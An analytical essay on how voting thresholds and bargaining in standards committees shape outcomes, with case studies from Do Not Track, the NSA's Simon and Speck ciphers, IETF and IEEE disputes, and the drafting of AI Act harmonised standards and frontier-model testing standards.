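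The committee failed to require encryption on the web, but encryption improved afterward because browser makers were willing to insist on it and had the market position to do so. AI safety measures seldom have backers in such a position. Roberts and Ziosi's interviews suggest that no group of customers has comparable leverage over AI developers, so a testing requirement that fails in committee is more likely to remain optional in practice.

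### Do Not Track

Do Not Track was a signal that browsers could send to websites to show that a user did not want companies to track them across the web. According to LWN, Microsoft and Apple added it to their browsers in early 2011, before the W3C formed a working group on tracking that September. Google added it to Chrome in November 2012. The group had to specify both the signal and how websites should respond to it.

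Advertisers earned money from tracking and could keep tracking if the W3C's Do Not Track group failed. In 2013 the Digital Advertising Alliance, an industry association, and Peter Swire, one of the group's chairs, both left. Consumer Watchdog's *Web Standards Group Plans To Continue Do-Not-Track Effort* reports that the W3C's chief executive promised to carry on "with renewed momentum", while Swire was among those who doubted it would succeed.

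The remaining members still produced the documents. W3C's *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (2019) sets out the practices a website could claim to follow when it received the signal. An earlier version had become a Candidate Recommendation in April 2016, the stage at which the W3C looks for evidence that developers can and will use a specification. According to W3C's *Tracking Protection Working Group*, the members tried in the last phase to show that the signal could be used to manage the consent to tracking that EU privacy law requires.

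The group closed on 17 January 2019. W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* attributes the closure to too little deployment and no sign of planned support. In an email exchange about the wording, which Seltzer joined for the W3C, group members had first proposed saying that too few W3C members were willing to implement the standard. One participant thought it more accurate to refer to websites instead.

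A lower voting threshold would probably not have saved Do Not Track. The advertisers' greatest advantage was that they could ignore the signal even if they lost a vote. Browser makers could send the signal but could not make websites obey it. With HTTP/2, by contrast, browser makers had been able to withhold something websites wanted.

A stricter legal default might have given advertisers more reason to agree, though the group's last two years cast some doubt on this. EU law already required consent for much tracking, but websites could ask for it in their own pop-ups without a common signal. A strict law makes companies want a standard only if following it is easier than complying in other ways. The presumption of conformity gives the AI Act's harmonised standards this advantage.

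### Simon and Speck

The blocking minority favored caution in the dispute over Simon and Speck, two families of ciphers that the NSA published in 2013 for devices with little computing power. In 2014 the American delegation proposed adding them to an ISO/IEC standard on lightweight ciphers, which the security subcommittee SC 27 maintains.

Many delegates distrusted the NSA, which had designed Simon and Speck. Menn (2017) recalls in *Distrustful U.S. allies force spy agency to back down in encryption fight* that NSA experts had earlier persuaded ISO to adopt an encryption component called Dual Elliptic Curve. In 2007 mathematicians showed that it could contain a back door, and ISO later withdrew its support. Critics also complained that the NSA had not explained how it designed Simon and Speck, and doubted that anyone needed them. Chris Mitchell, a British delegate, supported the ciphers because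 nobody had broken them. The NSA stated in an information paper that it knew of no way to exploit either one. But when experts on the committee asked whether the agency knew of attacks beyond the published ones, the NSA employees who edited the proposal refused to answer.

In the first ballot of national bodies, 15 approved the proposal, 8 opposed it and 26 abstained, leaving it one vote short of two thirds. The designers then supplied a 22-page explanation and withdrew every version that encrypts data in blocks smaller than 128 bits, because experts considered small blocks less secure. The proposal narrowly passed a second ballot, by 15 votes to 7, but opponents still found the explanation inadequate. The experts decided that sustained opposition remained and asked for another draft, which received 14 votes to 8. In April 2018, 8 of the 16 countries at a meeting in Wuhan voted to cancel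 the project, 4 wanted yet another draft and 4 abstained. SC 27 confirmed the cancellation.

Even before they won, the opponents got an explanation from the American delegation and the removal of the smaller versions of the ciphers. Without the two-thirds requirement, the delegation could have pushed every version through on the first ballot without explaining them. Buchanan and Tullock mostly treat bargaining as a drawback, but here it produced information the committee had been requesting for years.

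Nobody has shown that the ciphers were unsafe. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a test of how well language models can break ciphers, lists the smallest versions of both among those with no known practical break. Each cipher repeats a scrambling step many times. The best attacks listed defeat 23 of 32 repetitions for Simon and 14 of 22 for Speck, and even these take too much computation to carry out. This is some evidence against the critics' suspicions, although the list would not include a weakness known only to an intelligence agency.

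The delegates also gave up little by refusing, because the default was an existing standard with other ciphers in it. ESMT's *The NSA still gets their way when it comes to cryptographic standards* names two, PRESENT and CLEFIA. If the alternative had been to leave small devices with no encryption at all, the delegates would have found it much harder to reject a cipher they distrusted.

The minority could block Simon and Speck only in its own subcommittee, SC 27. NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update* reports that in November 2018 ISO published standards for using both ciphers in radio tags, the small chips that identify goods in a supply chain. A different subcommittee, SC 31, is responsible for those standards. New editions appeared in March 2026, and both still allow blocks of 64 and 96 bits, sizes that the designers had given up in SC 27. These standards cover only radio tags,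 and SC 27's refusal still kept the ciphers out of the general standard. But a company that makes radio tags can use the ciphers and truthfully say that it follows an ISO/IEC standard.

### The case for and against a high threshold

Supporters of high thresholds argue that people are more willing to join an organisation and follow its decisions if other members can't easily outvote them. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) reports that the academic literature associates unanimity with high compliance and a low risk of exploitation, but also with slow decisions. The overview is informal and relies partly on conversations with language models. It also notes that international technical unions began to use majority voting in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, partly because unanimity was impractical. Their technical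 experts were more willing than diplomats to accept being outvoted.

The evidence that consensus makes organisations more legitimate is fairly weak. Forethought summarises a survey in which people who worked at international organisations rated them as worse at solving problems when they decided by consensus. Respondents rated organisations as more legitimate when they admitted non-state participants and encouraged deliberation, but the summary does not link consensus rules to legitimacy. These are insiders' opinions, and the organisations differ from standards bodies in many ways.

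The argument about adoption is strongest for voluntary standards. If the companies that must implement a measure reject it, overruling them by vote may produce a standard that they don't implement, as the Do Not Track group discovered. A high threshold at least reveals their opposition before others spend years on the details. But it is a poor guide to adoption when the objectors' cooperation isn't needed. For example, some opponents of compulsory encryption in HTTP/2 wanted to inspect traffic passing through their networks, but browser makers did not need their help to encrypt it.

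The argument that overruling providers may leave a standard unused is weaker for harmonised standards under the AI Act. A provider that voted against a testing requirement through its national body still has a good reason to follow it, because doing so brings the presumption of conformity.

A high threshold also protects against bad measures, which matters more when a standard has legal effect. Suppose a majority of countries supports a test so easy that almost any hiring system would pass. Once the Commission cited the standard, those systems would gain the presumption of conformity. If a minority blocked the draft, the systems would still have to meet the law's broader duty without that presumption. The Commission could also refuse to cite the standard, but a committee that has already published a weak text has less reason to start again.

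The main argument against high thresholds is that they give this protection to whatever already exists, whether or not it deserves it. A company that profits from the absence of a standard and a delegation that fears a back door can block a standard with the same number of votes, whatever their motives. Requiring objectors to give technical reasons only partly helps, because a company that wants to avoid testing can usually find a real technical flaw in the test.

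## Which AI safety measures committees can agree on

Members who could block a draft often settle for changing it. Drafters can keep these members' support by replacing a limit with a procedure, turning "shall" into "should", letting each company set its own threshold, or moving a disputed passage into an annex. But drafters also write this way for other reasons, so the wording alone can't prove that anyone objected to a stronger version.

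### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines by which an organisation controls the AI it develops or uses. To be certified, an organisation must adopt an AI policy, assess risks, consider how its systems could affect individuals and society, audit itself and correct what goes wrong.

The standard lets each organisation decide how much risk is acceptable. An annex lists controls, such as recording where data came from, but the organisation can leave some out if it justifies doing so. The standard sets no maximum error rate and no conditions under which a company must keep a system off the market. Suppose two companies sell similar hiring software. One allows its software to wrongly reject up to 2 per cent of qualified applicants, and the other allows up to 20 per cent. Both could meet the standard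 if they document their criteria and follow their own procedures.

The structure of the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001 is weak evidence of a compromise about AI. ISO builds its management standards, including those on quality and the environment, on a common template, so much of that structure existed before the drafters discussed AI.

The European Commission assessed ISO/IEC 42001 against Article 17 of the AI Act and found that they differ in their concept of risk and in the overall objective of the management system. The standard defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can be good or bad for the organisation, while the Act defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. If hiring software turns away qualified disabled applicants, the company may lose little, because it can hire someone else, but the applicants may lose a great deal. An organisation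 that follows the standard has to consider such effects, but it decides how much weight to give them.

The Commission did not explain how the objectives differ. Presumably it meant that 42001 helps an organisation pursue its own aims responsibly, whereas Article 17 requires a system that ensures the provider's products comply with the Act.

JTC 21 wrote a separate standard, EN 18286, for Article 17. Its working group agreed on the draft unanimously on 14 October 2025, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The same working group had much more difficulty with the risk management standard, which drew more than 400 requests for reconsideration. One likely reason is that Article 17 already lists the procedures a provider needs, so the committee had less to decide. The procedural form of EN 18286 comes from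 the law, so it is weak evidence about bargaining among the drafters.

CEN and CENELEC asked their members whether to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged as a European standard, in an enquiry from November 2025 to February 2026. Adoption would not give the standard a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the EU AI Act.

### The Commission's review of the drafts

In February 2025 about a dozen officials from the Commission's digital department and its Joint Research Centre reviewed every draft harmonised standard for the AI Act against the checklist that the Commission applies to finished standards. One criterion is that requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it.

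The European Commission named three main problems: the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. It did not publish its comments on individual drafts, but its complaint about detail was probably that there was too little, because its 2025 request to the standards bodies had asked for detailed technical specifications. In its account, the Commission did not attribute any of these problems to objections from a minority.

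In a later review, the Commission found that the draft on cybersecurity needed several improvements before it could give a presumption of conformity. In late 2025, the drafters began what ETUC called a comprehensive redrafting. The new version, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, went out for public enquiry in May 2026.

It is more specific than a management standard. It has separate clauses on how to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that corrupt training data, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attempts to extract confidential information. Other clauses cover testing and the acceptance criteria for the tests.

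But the introduction contains a broad exception for techniques that are "not reasonably attainable", which lets the provider use another measure if it can justify the choice in its technical documentation. The stated reason is that AI security techniques are still developing and are more mature for some kinds of system than others. That justifies some flexibility, but the drafters could have required evidence that the substitute works equally well. As the principle stands, the provider's own explanation may be enough.

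The draft also moves its recommended organisational controls, including good software engineering practice, into an informative annex. A dispute may not be the reason, since the Commission's checklist discourages requirements aimed at the company. The draft also uses both ideas of risk that separated 42001 from the Act. It repeats the Act's definition, but a note on cybersecurity risk, based on an ISO/IEC standard, refers to harm to an organisation.

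JTC 21's working group on risk management also set aside contributions to a catalogue of AI risks so that it could finish the main standard sooner, and planned to return to them in 2026. By July a checklist of AI risks was under way as a technical report, which contains no requirements, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet. If this is the same project, a provider will be able to follow the risk management standard without working through the list.

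### Missing numbers for robustness and accuracy

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. Robustness means, roughly, that a system keeps working when conditions change. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that this definition is too abstract to test until someone specifies which aspect of performance should stay stable and which changes it should withstand.

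Two research groups tested systems that detect disease in medical images. One group tested a kidney cancer system against six methods of deliberately altering an image to fool the software, each at three strengths. The other trained a tuberculosis detector on chest X-rays from a hospital in China and tested it on American ones. Both groups measured how far performance fell, but passing one of these tests would be little evidence that a system could pass the other.

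At the time, the European bodies had adopted only one international document on robustness, a technical report giving an overview of methods for neural networks. Tamponi and colleagues concluded that neither existing nor planned standards would satisfy the Commission's request, and that generative and general-purpose models remained largely uncovered. They judged the planned standards from public descriptions because the drafts were confidential.

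The Commission asked for at least a range of technical options, with guidance on how to choose and apply them, rather than one robustness score for every system. The variety of AI systems explains why a standard sets no universal limit, but the standard still needs concrete options to meet the Commission's request.

Accuracy raises a similar problem. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) discusses a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8 per cent accurate. If 2 of every 1,000 moles are melanomas, software that labels every mole harmless would be 99.8 per cent accurate and miss every cancer. It would still meet a standard that required 99 per cent accuracy. A committee that refused to agree on that number would have blocked a weak measure.

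A better test would count missed cancers separately from false alarms, but someone would still have to decide how much worse a missed cancer is. Suppose detector A misses 2 cancers and sends 100 healthy people for unnecessary checks, while detector B misses 10 cancers and sends 20 healthy people. If one missed cancer counts as much as *U* false alarms, their total costs are:

- Detector A: 100 + 2*U*
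- Detector B: 20 + 10*U*

The costs are equal when *U* is 10. A is better if *U* is higher, and B is better if it is lower. More precise measurement would not settle the value of *U*, and some philosophers deny that any single number can express such a trade-off.

The acceptable level of accuracy also depends on how people use the system. If a detector replaces a dermatologist's examination, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues would require it to do better than dermatologists. If it only adds a check for people who would otherwise see a general practitioner, they think a lower level may be enough. They conclude that uniform thresholds cannot work. They expect the harmonised standard to specify how providers select, measure and document accuracy, but to leave the level to providers and ultimately to the authorities.

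The argument against uniform thresholds is convincing, but it doesn't rule out narrower ones. A standard for melanoma detectors could require any product that replaces a dermatologist to miss no more cancers than dermatologists do on the same images. JTC 21 and SC 42 are working on separate standards for computer vision and language systems, but the published scopes of these standards cover evaluation methods, and each standard still applies to very different products.

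In December 2025, ETUC expected the draft standard on accuracy and robustness, then part 2 of a framework on trustworthy AI, to go out for enquiry in February. In Portail Qualité's July 2026 list, part 2 is a standard on transparency and there is no entry for accuracy and robustness, though the list covers only major projects.

### Standards for general-purpose and frontier models

Governments and developers want to know whether the most capable general-purpose models, often called frontier models, could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and what a developer should do if a model could. They can't answer these questions with ordinary accuracy tests.

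JTC 21 has had little opportunity to answer them, because the Commission's request covers only high-risk systems. In September 2025 the technical board of CEN and CENELEC also postponed all new JTC 21 projects unrelated to the request until the requested standards had been through public enquiry. A frontier standard could therefore be missing even if every committee member wanted one.

SC 42, the international subcommittee, has no such restriction. As of July 2026 it had published 44 standards and was working on 48 more. Several deal with generative AI, but the subcommittee was slow to address it. In November 2025, three years after the release of ChatGPT, ISO/IEC members were still voting on an amendment to define the basic terms (ISO/IEC, 2025).

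Two documents in the ISO/IEC 42119 series come closest to a standard for dangerous-capability tests. Part 7 covers red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or cause harm. Its published scope describes "technology-agnostic guidance" on planning tests and reporting results. Someone testing whether a model would help with weapons could use it, but the scope does not name any capability to test for or any result that should delay a release.

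Part 8, on testing generative AI systems that take and produce text, is more ambitious. According to its ISO/IEC project page, it will contain requirements as well as guidance, and will cover safety as part of quality. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) describes it as the first international standard of its kind. Singapore put it forward for discussion at SC 42's April meeting. Both parts are planned as Technical Specifications.

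Outside the standards bodies, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out what developers should disclose when they test models for dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Developers often report too little about these tests for readers to judge the results. Even this specialised document is about reporting, so it would help outsiders see whether a model is dangerous, but a developer could follow it and still release a dangerous model.

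Incident reporting has progressed further. SC 42 is writing ISO/IEC 25870, which ETUC listed in November 2025 as a "reporting framework" for AI incidents. By July 2026 its title referred to "data elements" for reporting them. The new title suggests a narrower document that specifies what a report contains, but perhaps not who must report or how soon. The change might reflect a compromise or only a clearer description. For now the most detailed EU instrument is the code of practice for general-purpose models, according to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on security incidents involving AI agents.

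Agents are systems that carry out a series of actions using other software, such as sending emails or making payments. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that the draft harmonised standards do not use "agent" as a separate category, though the risk management draft requires providers to consider how autonomous a system is. Security researchers have published detailed classifications of attacks on agents, but too late to be included in the cybersecurity draft as it stood in January 2026. SC 42 planned to add terms for agents to its vocabulary.

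The other standards bodies have done less on frontier models. Roberts and Ziosi mention an IEEE project, P3419, that will establish criteria for evaluating large language models, and a published IEEE standard, 7003-2024, that gives processes for dealing with bias. In 2025, ETSI published baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems, which deal with protecting a model from attackers rather than assessing the harm users could do with it. ETSI is also writing standards for products such as browsers and firewalls under another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act.

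As of late 2026, none of these bodies appears to have published a standard for testing whether a model has dangerous capabilities. None appears to have a standard, published or in progress, that requires developers to add safeguards once a model reaches a specified level of capability, or that forbids the release of a model that fails a safety test.

### Why committees write procedures

The simplest explanation for the lack of agreed limits on dangerous capabilities is that reliable tests don't exist yet. *STREAM (ChemBio)* describes dangerous-capability testing as an emerging discipline with many known problems. A committee that set a limit now might choose one that has little connection to actual danger.

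Companies' own safety policies are a useful comparison because a company can set a limit without asking a committee. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a version of Anthropic's policy under which some capabilities might require stronger safeguards, at thresholds the company would decide later. As of July 2025, xAI had named its benchmarks for tracking dangerous capabilities but not the scores that would trigger a response, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025).

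So numerical thresholds can be missing even where nobody has a veto. Measurement may be the obstacle, but a company may also leave a threshold blank because it wants to stay free to release its next model, and it would have the same reason to oppose a threshold in a committee.

Another explanation is that standards bodies are badly suited to value judgements. Participants have to present their disagreements as technical ones, and one expert told Roberts and Ziosi that committees therefore concentrate on defining proper procedure. An ISO/IEC report on bias, for instance, treats it as a special case of inaccuracy and does not deal directly with fairness. National laws also conflict. Under the American "four-fifths rule", a selection process may be discriminatory if one group's success rate is less than 80 per cent of the most successful group's. One interviewee said a standard based on this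 rule would be illegal to use in the United Kingdom.

On this view, elected legislators should decide how many wrongful rejections or missed cancers are acceptable, and committees should work out how to count them. But the EU's legislators wrote "appropriate" and left the details to standards. If the committee then leaves the level to the provider, the company selling the system makes the value judgement. Once the Commission cites such a standard, the company may also gain a presumption of conformity for following a procedure in which it chose the acceptable level itself.

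Value judgements do not always prevent numerical limits either. Any limit above zero on lead in food also involves a judgement about how much harm to accept in return for cheaper or more plentiful food.

The remaining explanation is that minorities have blocked stronger measures. The gridlock model predicts weak texts when the default is no standard and some members prefer that outcome. No documented case of this exists in the AI standards, though few would become public because working documents are confidential. The Commission has blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise.

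Standards on human oversight provide some indirect evidence that it matters what rules apply if a committee fails to agree. SC 42's ISO/IEC 42105 offers only guidance, while ETUC reports that JTC 21's draft on the same subject also contains requirements. Many of the same countries belong to both committees, but JTC 21, the European one, is writing for a law that already requires human oversight, so companies would have that duty even if the committee refused to agree on requirements. The committees also differ in their membership and voting rules, so this single case is only suggestive.

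The variety of uses and the need for value judgements are enough to explain why there is no universal threshold for accuracy or robustness. They explain less well why narrower standards also avoid limits, or why providers have broad discretion to replace a security measure. Poor measurement and the EU's choice of a code of practice probably explain much of the gap for frontier models. Neither prevents SC 42 from writing a rule without a number, such as requiring an outside team to test a model before its developer releases it.

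### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Successive drafts, with the comments on each, would be the best evidence of whether the voting rule kept a numerical limit out of a standard. If an early draft contained a limit that most members supported, and it disappeared after a few national bodies threatened to vote no, that would suggest a veto. If no member ever proposed a limit, the voting rule is unlikely to be responsible, unless the drafters left it out because they expected to lose the vote.

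A rougher test is to compare published documents. Technical Specifications are easier to pass than International Standards, so they should contain more limits if minorities are blocking limits. But ISO and IEC tend to use Technical Specifications for less mature subjects, where limits should be rarer because measurement is poor. Finding more limits in Technical Specifications would therefore be fairly strong evidence of vetoes, but finding fewer would be weak evidence against them because the immaturity of the subjects could explain the result.

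Several laboratories could test the measurement explanation by applying the same method to the same AI system. If their results differ widely, a committee has good reason not to set a limit. If the results agree closely and the committee still sets no limit, it must have another reason.

Standards for a single product, such as melanoma detectors, cover a much narrower range of uses. If these also lacked limits, variety of uses could not be the main cause. Legislators could test the remaining explanation, that committees lack political guidance, by making the value judgement themselves. They could require, for instance, that a medical system miss no more cases than the doctors it replaces. A committee that had lacked only this guidance could then write the test and set the pass mark. Continued deadlock would suggest that its members disagreed about something else, or that some of them preferred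 to have no limit.

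## How disagreement turns into delay

A minority that can block a draft can also hold out for one it prefers. While each side waits for the other to give way, the committee publishes nothing and the default outcome applies. Economists call this a war of attrition and have used the same model for labour strikes, companies deciding when to leave a market, and competition between animals.

### Two firms and one standard

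The economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner applied the model to standards committees in 1988. They compared a committee with a market contest in which each firm tries to win by getting its own design adopted first. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) summarises their finding that the committee more often ends with a common standard, but the market picks a winner sooner.

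A simple version of the model explains the delay. Suppose two firms have each developed a method for testing AI systems, and a committee must choose one. Winning is worth W = 10 to a firm. Losing is worth L = 4, because the firm has to rebuild its tests around its rival's method but still gets a common standard. Each year without a standard reduces each firm's payoff by c = 1, and neither can pay the other to give way.

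A firm that knew its rival would never concede would do best to concede at once. If it knew its rival was about to concede, it would wait. In the symmetric solution neither firm can predict the other, and each is equally willing to concede now or to wait a little longer. Say the rival concedes at a rate of r per year. Waiting for a short time t costs ct and brings a chance rt of gaining W − L, the difference between winning and losing. Cost and benefit are equal when r = c/(W − L), which is one sixth per year here. Either firm may concede first, so the deadlock ends at twice that rate, and the expected delay is

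(W − L)/(2c) = (10 − 4)/2 = 3 years.

On average, the firms lose as much from the delay as they gain by holding out. Each has an even chance of getting 10 or 4, an average of 7, but loses 3 to the delay. That leaves 4, the same as if it had conceded on the first day. If the committee had tossed a coin that day, each firm could have expected 7. After three years of deadlock, the expected further wait is still three years, and about 14 per cent of such deadlocks last more than six years.

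If the cost of waiting halves for both firms, the expected delay doubles to six years. The effect is less clear if only one firm's cost falls. If the second firm's cost falls to 0.1 a year, the model has a solution in which neither firm can predict when the other will concede. The expected delay then rises to about five and a half years, and the patient firm usually gives way. That is hard to believe, and the model has another solution in which the impatient firm expects to be outlasted and concedes immediately. Simcoe (2010) writes in *Standard Setting Committees* that a large imbalance will presumably bring the stronger side a quick win. A firm's patience may therefore matter more than the merits of its proposal.

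The model assumes that both firms prefer either standard to none. A firm that would rather have no testing requirement has no reason ever to concede, so the committee has to outvote it, weaken the text to win its support, or give up on the standard.

### What a committee can learn by waiting

*Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) models a dispute in which each sponsor knows how good its own proposal is, but not how good its rival's is. Both sponsors benefit from a better standard, so one with a poor proposal gains less from winning and gives way earlier. The delay therefore reveals which proposal is better, and that proposal wins, whereas a coin toss would ignore quality.

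The loss from delay depends on what Farrell and Simcoe call vested interest, (W − L)/L, which is 1.5 in the example above. Delays disappear as it approaches zero. When it is high, the loss can exceed the value of the better standard. For one family of quality distributions, they find that a war of attrition beats an immediate random choice only if the average proposal is more than W/L times as good as the worst (2.5 times if W = 10 and L = 4). A neutral member with a casting vote can sometimes do better than either method.

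The result is less encouraging if sponsors differ in patience as well as in the quality of their proposals. Farrell and Simcoe note that small firms are often keener than large ones to have a standard, so a war of attrition may favour the large firms' proposals.

Committees spend the time bargaining, so holding more meetings would not help much. In 1994 the IEC reported that it had cut the time for approving and publishing standards by 60 per cent, but that drafting took about as long as before. Deadlines may not work either. A committee can threaten to abandon a project if its members don't agree by a certain date, but if they all still want a standard, they can start again the next day.

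### When delay is worthwhile

Besides waiting, members of real committees can improve their proposals and offer concessions, such as a technical change or a cheaper patent licence. Simcoe includes both options in a bargaining model.

In each round, every member spends resources to take part and may come up with a better version of its proposal. The member with the best proposal then puts it to the others, along with any concessions, and the committee adopts it only if everyone accepts. How long this takes depends on ω, the private benefit of winning, and γ, which measures how well concessions work. A concession that takes 1 unit of benefit from the proposer gives the recipient γ units, so concessions work as well as cash when γ is 1 and are useless when it is 0.

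These, together with the losses from waiting, determine a cut-off, q\*, the lowest quality that the committee will accept. A higher cut-off means a longer search. Suppose each meeting produces a draft whose value to the members as a group is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, and the group loses 0.45 for each meeting it holds. The members do best by accepting the first draft worth at least 7, which takes 3.3 meetings on average. If rivalry makes them hold out for a draft worth at least 9, they need ten meetings on average. The average value of the accepted draft rises from 8.5 to 9.5, but the group loses 3 from the extra meetings.

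Some delay is efficient, because an early draft may be poor and the next may be much better. Simcoe shows that the committee sets the best quality cut-off for its members if nobody gains privately from winning, or if concessions transfer value as fully as cash would. When members have private stakes and concessions lose value in the transfer, the cut-off is too high. Losers keep searching in the hope that their own proposal will win, and the proposer can't compensate them enough to stop.

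The longer search doesn't guarantee a better standard. If concessions are difficult because competition law discourages payments between members, the final text should be better. But much of that gain may disappear if the difficulty is that each concession adds an awkward feature to satisfy someone.

AI test methods are still improving, which is a good reason for some delay. A committee that had settled on robustness tests in 2023 would probably want to replace them by now. But the model defines efficient delay by what suits the committee's members and, like Buchanan and Tullock's calculation, leaves out people without a vote.

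### The slowdown at the IETF

Simcoe tested the model on the IETF's work from 1993 to 2003, when the internet changed from a research network into a commercial one. Academics and government researchers had dominated the organisation's early meetings. People from private companies made up roughly half of participants in 1993 and more than 80 per cent by 2001.

Simcoe measured how much money was at stake in each working group by the share of company email domains on its mailing list, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio. Commercially important technology may also be more complicated, in which case its standards would take longer even if nobody fought over them. To account for this, Simcoe used the informational and experimental documents that IETF working groups also publish as a control group. These non-standards go through the same procedure as standards, but they carry no endorsement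 and nobody has to follow them, so companies have little reason to fight over them.

His sample contained 2,601 drafts from 249 working groups. Drafts that became standards took 774 days on average, and those published without becoming standards took 595. The gap widened by an estimated 7.8 days for each percentage point increase in the share of company participants. That share grew by about 30 percentage points over the period, which implies roughly eight additional months for a typical standard.

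Other methods give higher and lower figures:

| Comparison | Extra days per percentage point | Extra months over 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| All published documents | 7.8 | 8 |
| Standards and non-standards matched for similar characteristics | 6.8 | 7 |
| Documents from the same working group | 5.4 | 5 |
| Correcting for drafts that may have changed category | 12.3 | 12 |
| Standards only, with no control group | 4.2 | 4 |

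All five estimates point in the same direction. As company participation rose, standards became slower by about 4.5 days per point, while non-standards became faster by about 3.3 days. The main estimate of 7.8 days is the sum of the two. The eight-month figure is therefore right only if standards would also have become faster without conflict. If they would have kept their old pace, commercialisation added four to five months.

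Some of the details fit the theory. The effect was largest for applications and data transport, where companies were launching new products, and small or absent for the older protocols underneath. Standards with academic or non-profit authors had about five months of additional delay, but this falls to three months in comparisons within the same working group, an estimate too uncertain to rule out zero. Simcoe's explanation is that these authors had less to offer in a bargain, since they rarely had patents to license or votes to trade in other committees. If this explanation is right, it matters for AI safety, because the researchers and civil society groups who propose stricter measures also have little to offer.

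The study has several limits. Authors sometimes moved a controversial draft out of the standards category. One document went through 48 revisions as an intended standard before the IETF published it as informational. The main estimates leave out the roughly 40 per cent of drafts that expired or were still unfinished. Company participation may reflect a technology's importance as well as the conflict over it. An earlier chapter, *Delay and de jure standardization* (Simcoe, 2009), named complexity among the other influences on speed.

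The published version, *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2012), also links the slowdown to conflicts over who would gain from commercialisation. Its abstract gives no figure in days, so the 7.8 days should be read as a result of the 2010 draft.

The IETF used rough consensus throughout the period, so the data are good evidence that higher stakes slow a consensus process. They cannot show how much faster a majority vote would have been.

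### Video calls in the browser

WebRTC is a set of standards that lets people make video calls from a web browser without installing extra software. Two browsers can exchange video only if they share a codec, the software that compresses and decompresses it, so the IETF's working group wanted to make at least one codec compulsory. The group had chosen the compulsory audio codecs with relatively little argument, according to Gal's *VP8 and H.264 to both become mandatory for WebRTC*, but the decision on video took about three years.

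*VP8 as RTCWEB Mandatory to Implement* (Alvestrand and Grange, 2013) proposed VP8 on behalf of Google. *H.264 as Mandatory to Implement Video Codec for WebRTC* (Burman, Isomaki and colleagues, 2014) proposed H.264 and carried the names of Ericsson, Nokia, Microsoft, BlackBerry, Qualcomm, Orange, Cisco and Apple. webrtcHacks, a website for developers, reported that nobody disputed the quality of either codec. Developers could use VP8 without paying royalties, while H.264 already worked with a huge amount of equipment. When the chairs tried to settle the matter, the people in the room leaned towards H.264, while webrtcHacks roughly estimated that about three quarters of the remote participants preferred VP8. The chairs declared that there was no consensus.

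*MTI Video Codec* (Roach, November 2014) proposed a compromise. Browsers and other WebRTC devices would have to support both codecs, but the group intended to reconsider the requirement for non-browser devices if one of the codecs became royalty-free. A product that supported neither codec could still be called "WebRTC compatible".

The IETF's minutes of that month's meeting show that participants disagreed about how much further delay mattered. Andrew Allen, who opposed the compromise, argued that H.264 would become the default if the group made no decision. Bernard Aboba of Microsoft thought the industry would solve the problem without the IETF. Anyone who expected this and preferred H.264 had little to lose by waiting. Others were tired of the delay. Jonathan Rosenberg of Cisco had put his name to the H.264 proposal but pleaded for the compromise, and Randall Jesup, who would have chosen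 VP8 alone, said he could "stomach" it. More people hummed in favour than against, and the chair declared rough consensus.

The agreement shifted some of the burden onto people who had not caused the deadlock. In December, Erik Lagerway, whose company sold tools to developers, objected on the mailing list that the group was imposing two codecs on them. Ekr (2014), in *confirming sense of the room*, disputed his reading of the draft, pointing to the looser "compatible" category.

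A committee that can't choose between two AI safety tests could copy this solution and include both. If the standard requires both tests, providers pay more and the public loses nothing. If each provider can choose which test to use, the standard is only as strict as the easier one. A committee that needs providers' votes is more likely to agree on the second version because it costs them less.

### Ultra-wideband

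The IEEE group 802.15.3a did not reach a compromise. In December 2002, IEEE approved the group's project to write a standard for ultra-wideband, a radio technology that could send video and large files over a few metres. An alliance led by Intel wanted to divide the spectrum into many bands. A rival camp, led by Motorola and its chip business (which later became Freescale), wanted to send pulses across a much wider range of frequencies.

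A proposal needed 75 per cent in a confirmation vote. In January 2005 the Motorola camp's proposal received 82 votes to 70, or 53.9 per cent (Wineinger, 2005, *Monterey Meeting Minutes*). Opposition from 39 of the 152 voters would have been enough to defeat it. The chair had introduced anonymous voting, partly because of concerns about block voting.

Opponents gave technical reasons for their votes in 26 sets of comments. One opponent offered to reconsider after a convincing demonstration that the radio worked at ten metres. The proposal's supporters replied that the group's criteria did not require a hardware demonstration at that stage, but that several public ones had taken place anyway. After these replies, the proposal was still far short of 75 per cent. Some objectors may have been sincere, but one would also expect this pattern if most people had already chosen a side.

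A year later the members voted to disband the group, with 94.7 per cent in favour, Microwave Journal reported. In *withdrawal of the 802.15.3a PAR*, the chair, Heile (2006), described a "total deadlock" in which one camp was willing to accept a joint proposal, while the other was not and had enough votes to block progress. He added that it was probably too early for a standard anyway, because regulators in much of the world had not yet decided what to allow.

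A simple majority rule would have given the group a winner in January 2005, but a common industry standard would have been much less certain, because the losing camp could still have sold its own products. The simple model leaves out this alternative. If each side values its chance of winning in the market more than what it would get by losing in the committee, neither will concede.

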